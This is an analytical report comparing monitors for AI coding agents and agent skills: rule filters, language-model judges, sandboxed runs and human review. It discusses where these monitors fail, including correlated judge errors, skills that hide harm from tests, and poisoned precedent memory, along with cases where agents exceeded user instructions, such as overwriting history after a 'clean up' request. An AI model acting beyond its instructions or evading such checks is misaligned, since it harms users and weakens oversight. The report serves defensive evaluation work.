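The rules have perfect recall in this test partly because Hou and Yang set the threshold just below the lowest score of any malicious skill in it. On new skills, the rules might exclude some malicious ones from all further checks.

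The vote does not catch errors that all three models share. SkillSieve clears a skill at this stage only if all three models call it safe, so every model must have misjudged the three malicious skills that the vote cleared. Four other skills got two votes for "safe" and one for "malicious". SkillSieve blocks such skills until a person has reviewed them. One of the four was malicious, and a simple majority vote would have cleared it.

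Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar trade-off for a runtime check. Claude Code is a coding agent, and its auto mode uses a language model instead of the user to approve risky actions. The model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that favours blocking. If it flags an action, it re-examines the same material, reasoning step by step. This second check cut the false-positive rate on 10,000 real actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

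The second figure comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, so the true rate could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code hasn't necessarily approved overwriting the project's history.

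### AgentTrust's confidence gate

In version 1 of *AgentTrust*, either the rules or an optional judge, DeepSeek-V3, could raise an alarm. If the rules blocked an action, the block stood. Otherwise, the judge gave a second verdict, and the more severe of the two applied. In version 2, the judge can still only make the rules' verdict more severe, and now only if its reported confidence passes a threshold.

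| Test set | Arrangement | Correct verdicts | False-positive rate | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 actions | Rules alone | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| 300 actions | Always-on judge | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| 300 actions | Gated judge (Claude Opus 4.8) | 96.7% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 630 actions | Rules alone | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| 630 actions | Always-on judge | 90.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
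| 630 actions | Gated judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 98.3% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

Accuracy fell on both sets with the always-on judge. On the larger set, which has 188 harmless and 344 dangerous actions, the judge prevented about 21 misses and added about five false alarms, yet correct verdicts fell by about 31. Most of the loss must therefore come from errors in severity, such as a "block" where the right answer was "warn". Chenglin Yang instead attributes the drop to both sets containing more harmless actions than dangerous ones, which is not true of the larger set. Yang recommends the always-on judge where a missed attack would be very harmful, and the rules alone where interruptions matter more.

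The gate prevented most of the misses without adding false alarms, but part of the improvement may come from the newer judges. The figures for the gated judge are also the best result for each test set. Yang set the thresholds by hand, and GPT-5.5 needed a stricter threshold than the Claude models because it flagged too much. The thresholds would need retuning for a new model or new traffic.

Because the judge can't overrule a false alarm from the rules, the gate works badly when the rules are poor. The rules flagged 22.4% of harmless actions in the held-out set of 189 actions. On that set, the combination was right about 78% of the time and the best judge alone about 85%. Version 2 of *AgentTrust* therefore relies on the rules for familiar traffic and mainly on the judge for unfamiliar traffic. An operator would need a test to tell the two apart, and the design doesn't include one.

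### Rules and precedents learned from verdicts

Version 2 also tries to reuse the judge's work. If the judge finds a danger with a fixed signature, such as a particular command option, AgentTrust turns the signature into a new rule. The next time the signature appears, the rule handles it without a call to the judge.

Reusing a judge's past verdicts doesn't work for actions whose danger depends on context. Yang cached the judge's verdicts and gave each new action the verdict on the most similar earlier one. On 98 semantic cases from the held-out set, the cache was right only about 58% of the time, roughly as often as if it had always given the most common verdict. Restricting it to very close matches didn't help, because the closest match to a theft is often its harmless counterpart, and no similarity threshold gave 95% precision.

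Version 2 instead retrieves similar past cases, or precedents, and gives them to the judge, which still decides the new case itself. The quality of the precedents matters:

| Method | Correct on 98 semantic cases |
|---|---|
| Cached verdict, no judge | About 58% |
| Judge without precedents | 70% |
| Judge with precedents from its own verdicts | 72% |
| Judge with correctly labelled precedents | 79% |
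| Judge with precedents that two judges agreed on | 84% |

When the judge's verdicts went into the memory unchecked, only 70% of the precedents were correct, and accuracy on monitoring and difficult harmless cases fell from 81% to 78%. The share of correct precedents rose to 97% when a precedent was stored only if Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on it. This check requires a second model call and discards 38% of the candidate precedents.

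Yang describes the 79% reached with correct labels as a ceiling, yet the memory based on agreement between two judges reached 84%. The difference of about five cases could be chance, or cases that both judges agree on may be more helpful examples. Both judges come from Anthropic, so they may share blind spots. If both approve a new kind of attack, the mistake enters the memory and can mislead the judge about similar attacks later.

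To test the whole system, Yang simulated 30 streams of 1,500 actions each. As AgentTrust learned rules, the share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50% to 44%. Accuracy on the cases that rules couldn't decide rose from 71% to 80%, but overall accuracy rose only from 84% to 85%. Yang expects greater savings on ordinary traffic, where fewer actions need the judge.

This test replayed verdicts recorded earlier, so the judge never responded to new actions as they arrived. It therefore can't show how the system would handle changing attacks or mistakes that spread from the judge to both the rules and the memory.

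Yang also reports that AgentTrust blocked none of 45,000 simulated harmless actions. The simulation repeats a much smaller set of test cases, so this is weaker evidence than 45,000 separate tests. The result also doesn't count warnings or requests for review. When GPT-5.5 judged the 630 actions on its own, it blocked no harmless actions but gave 19.7% of the harmless ones a warning or sent them for review. At that rate, a developer whose agent takes 200 harmless actions a day would face about 40 interruptions a day.

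### Adding a sandboxed run

*The Devil Wears Markdown* combines a sandboxed run with rules and language models in three stages:

1. The static stage searches the skill with regular expressions and YARA rules and grades each match by severity.
2. In the dynamic stage, Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill with dummy data for up to five minutes. It skips dangerous steps and notes what it skipped, while other software records system calls, network traffic and changes to files.
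3. In the agentic stage, a planning model assigns questions to smaller models, which examine the evidence and look up known attacks. An evaluating model then gives a verdict and cites the evidence for it. If three rounds don't settle the case, it goes to a person, though this never happened in the test.

The dynamic stage gives more weight to what happened than to what the agent wrote about it. A suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points, depending on severity. It keeps all of them if the sandbox recorded the behaviour, but only 45%, capped at 25 points, if the only evidence is a remark by the agent. A skill needs 35 points to count as malicious at this stage, so one such remark can't get it classified as malicious.

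The test used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that were not used in development. The researchers kept the same language models and changed only what the models received, to measure what each kind of evidence adds.

| Evidence | Malicious flagged | Harmless flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's content only | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 | 0.70 |
| Content and rule matches | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 | 0.50 |
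| Content and sandboxed run | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.89 |

The full system had a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 8%. The sandboxed run helped most. Adding only the rule matches removed most of the false alarms but nearly halved the number of malicious skills found. The paper doesn't explain this drop, but misleading rule matches may have caused it, since the YARA rules produced an average of 106 alerts for each harmless skill and 60 for each malicious one.

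Cisco's scanner with a small language model also found 68 of the 80 malicious skills, but it flagged 40 of the 60 harmless ones. The full system used both much larger models and a sandbox, so this comparison doesn't show which of them caused the difference in results.

The choice of skills may also favour the sandbox. Half of the malicious skills in the whole collection came from MalSkillBench, which keeps generated examples only if their harmful behaviour has appeared in a sandbox. Skills that hide their behaviour during tests are therefore probably rarer here than among real attacks. On a hub where 0.3% of skills are malicious, the measured error rates would still mean that only about 3% of flagged skills were malicious.

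The paper doesn't report the total cost or running time. The agentic stage alone took an average of 156 seconds per skill on eight A100 graphics processors. At that speed, checking the 67,453 ClawHub skills from the scanner comparison one after another would take about four months, not counting the sandboxed runs. A hub would probably have to use this method only on skills that a faster check had flagged, so it wouldn't catch anything the faster check missed.

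More evidence doesn't guarantee a better verdict. One harmless skill, *research-lookup*, downloads an installation script from the maker of a tool it uses and sends an access key to the service that needs it. Its dynamic score was 27.5, below the threshold. One entry in the final report listed the installation command as harmless with 100% confidence, while another listed it as remote code execution with 92% confidence. The evaluating model still scored the skill 92 and classified it as malware.

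### What a sandboxed run can't show

A sandboxed run can reveal facts that are unclear from the files, such as a web address that the program builds while running, but a clean result applies only to what the program did during that run.

Suppose a skill does harm in 5% of runs, at random. *The Devil Wears Markdown* ran each skill once, which would have a 95% chance of missing the harm. Ten runs would still have a 60% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repetition doesn't help if the harm depends on something the sandbox never provides, such as a real customer account or a particular date.

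The result of a sandboxed run also depends on the agent, which chooses which parts of the skill to try and may refuse an instruction that another agent would follow. *AgentTrap* points out that static analysis can't establish whether a particular combination of model, software and environment will handle a malicious skill safely. A sandboxed run can test one combination, but its result may not hold for others.

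A sandboxed run also cannot determine whether an action is ethically acceptable. A log could show that the calendar agent sent Maya's appointment to her manager, but not whether Maya had agreed or whether managers should receive such information.

### Blocking, warning or asking a person

According to OpenClaw, ClawHub handles each skill based on the verdict from VirusTotal's language-model analysis. It makes benign skills available immediately, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that the maintainers call the scanning "not a silver bullet", because a well-hidden prompt injection may get through.

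The verdict alone isn't enough to choose the response, because the costs of a mistake differ. Let *p* be the probability that an item is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful item gets through and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a wrongful block, the hub should block when *p* is above 9%. In the example at the start of this section, a flag from the rules alone (3.7%) wouldn't justify a block, but flags from both checkers would if their errors were independent (26%). If the errors had a correlation of 0.2, the decision would be borderline.

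An operator can also make wrongful blocks less disruptive. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and lets it look for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually means one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

| Response | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | The evidence is strong, the harm would be serious and a mistake is easy to correct | A skill contains known malware, or an agent tries to send passwords to an unapproved server |
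| Warning | The user has the facts and the authority to accept the risk | A skill discloses that it uses the login session already on the user's computer |
| Human review | The checkers disagree, a fact about consent is missing or the standard is in dispute | An agent wants to delete production data after a vague request, or to tell a manager why an employee is absent |

Warnings are a poor substitute for blocks, because people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

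The testers also added little to auto mode. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of commands overall. If their errors had been independent of the model's, they would have caught about 16. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers may have been less careful than they would have been on their own projects. But the fall in attention during a session is a good reason to keep prompts rare.

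Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That review should be more than another permission prompt. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but the gap suggests that people look more closely when they have one substantial decision to make. A reviewer who sees the whole plan can also consider what the agent is trying to achieve, which is often unclear from a single command.
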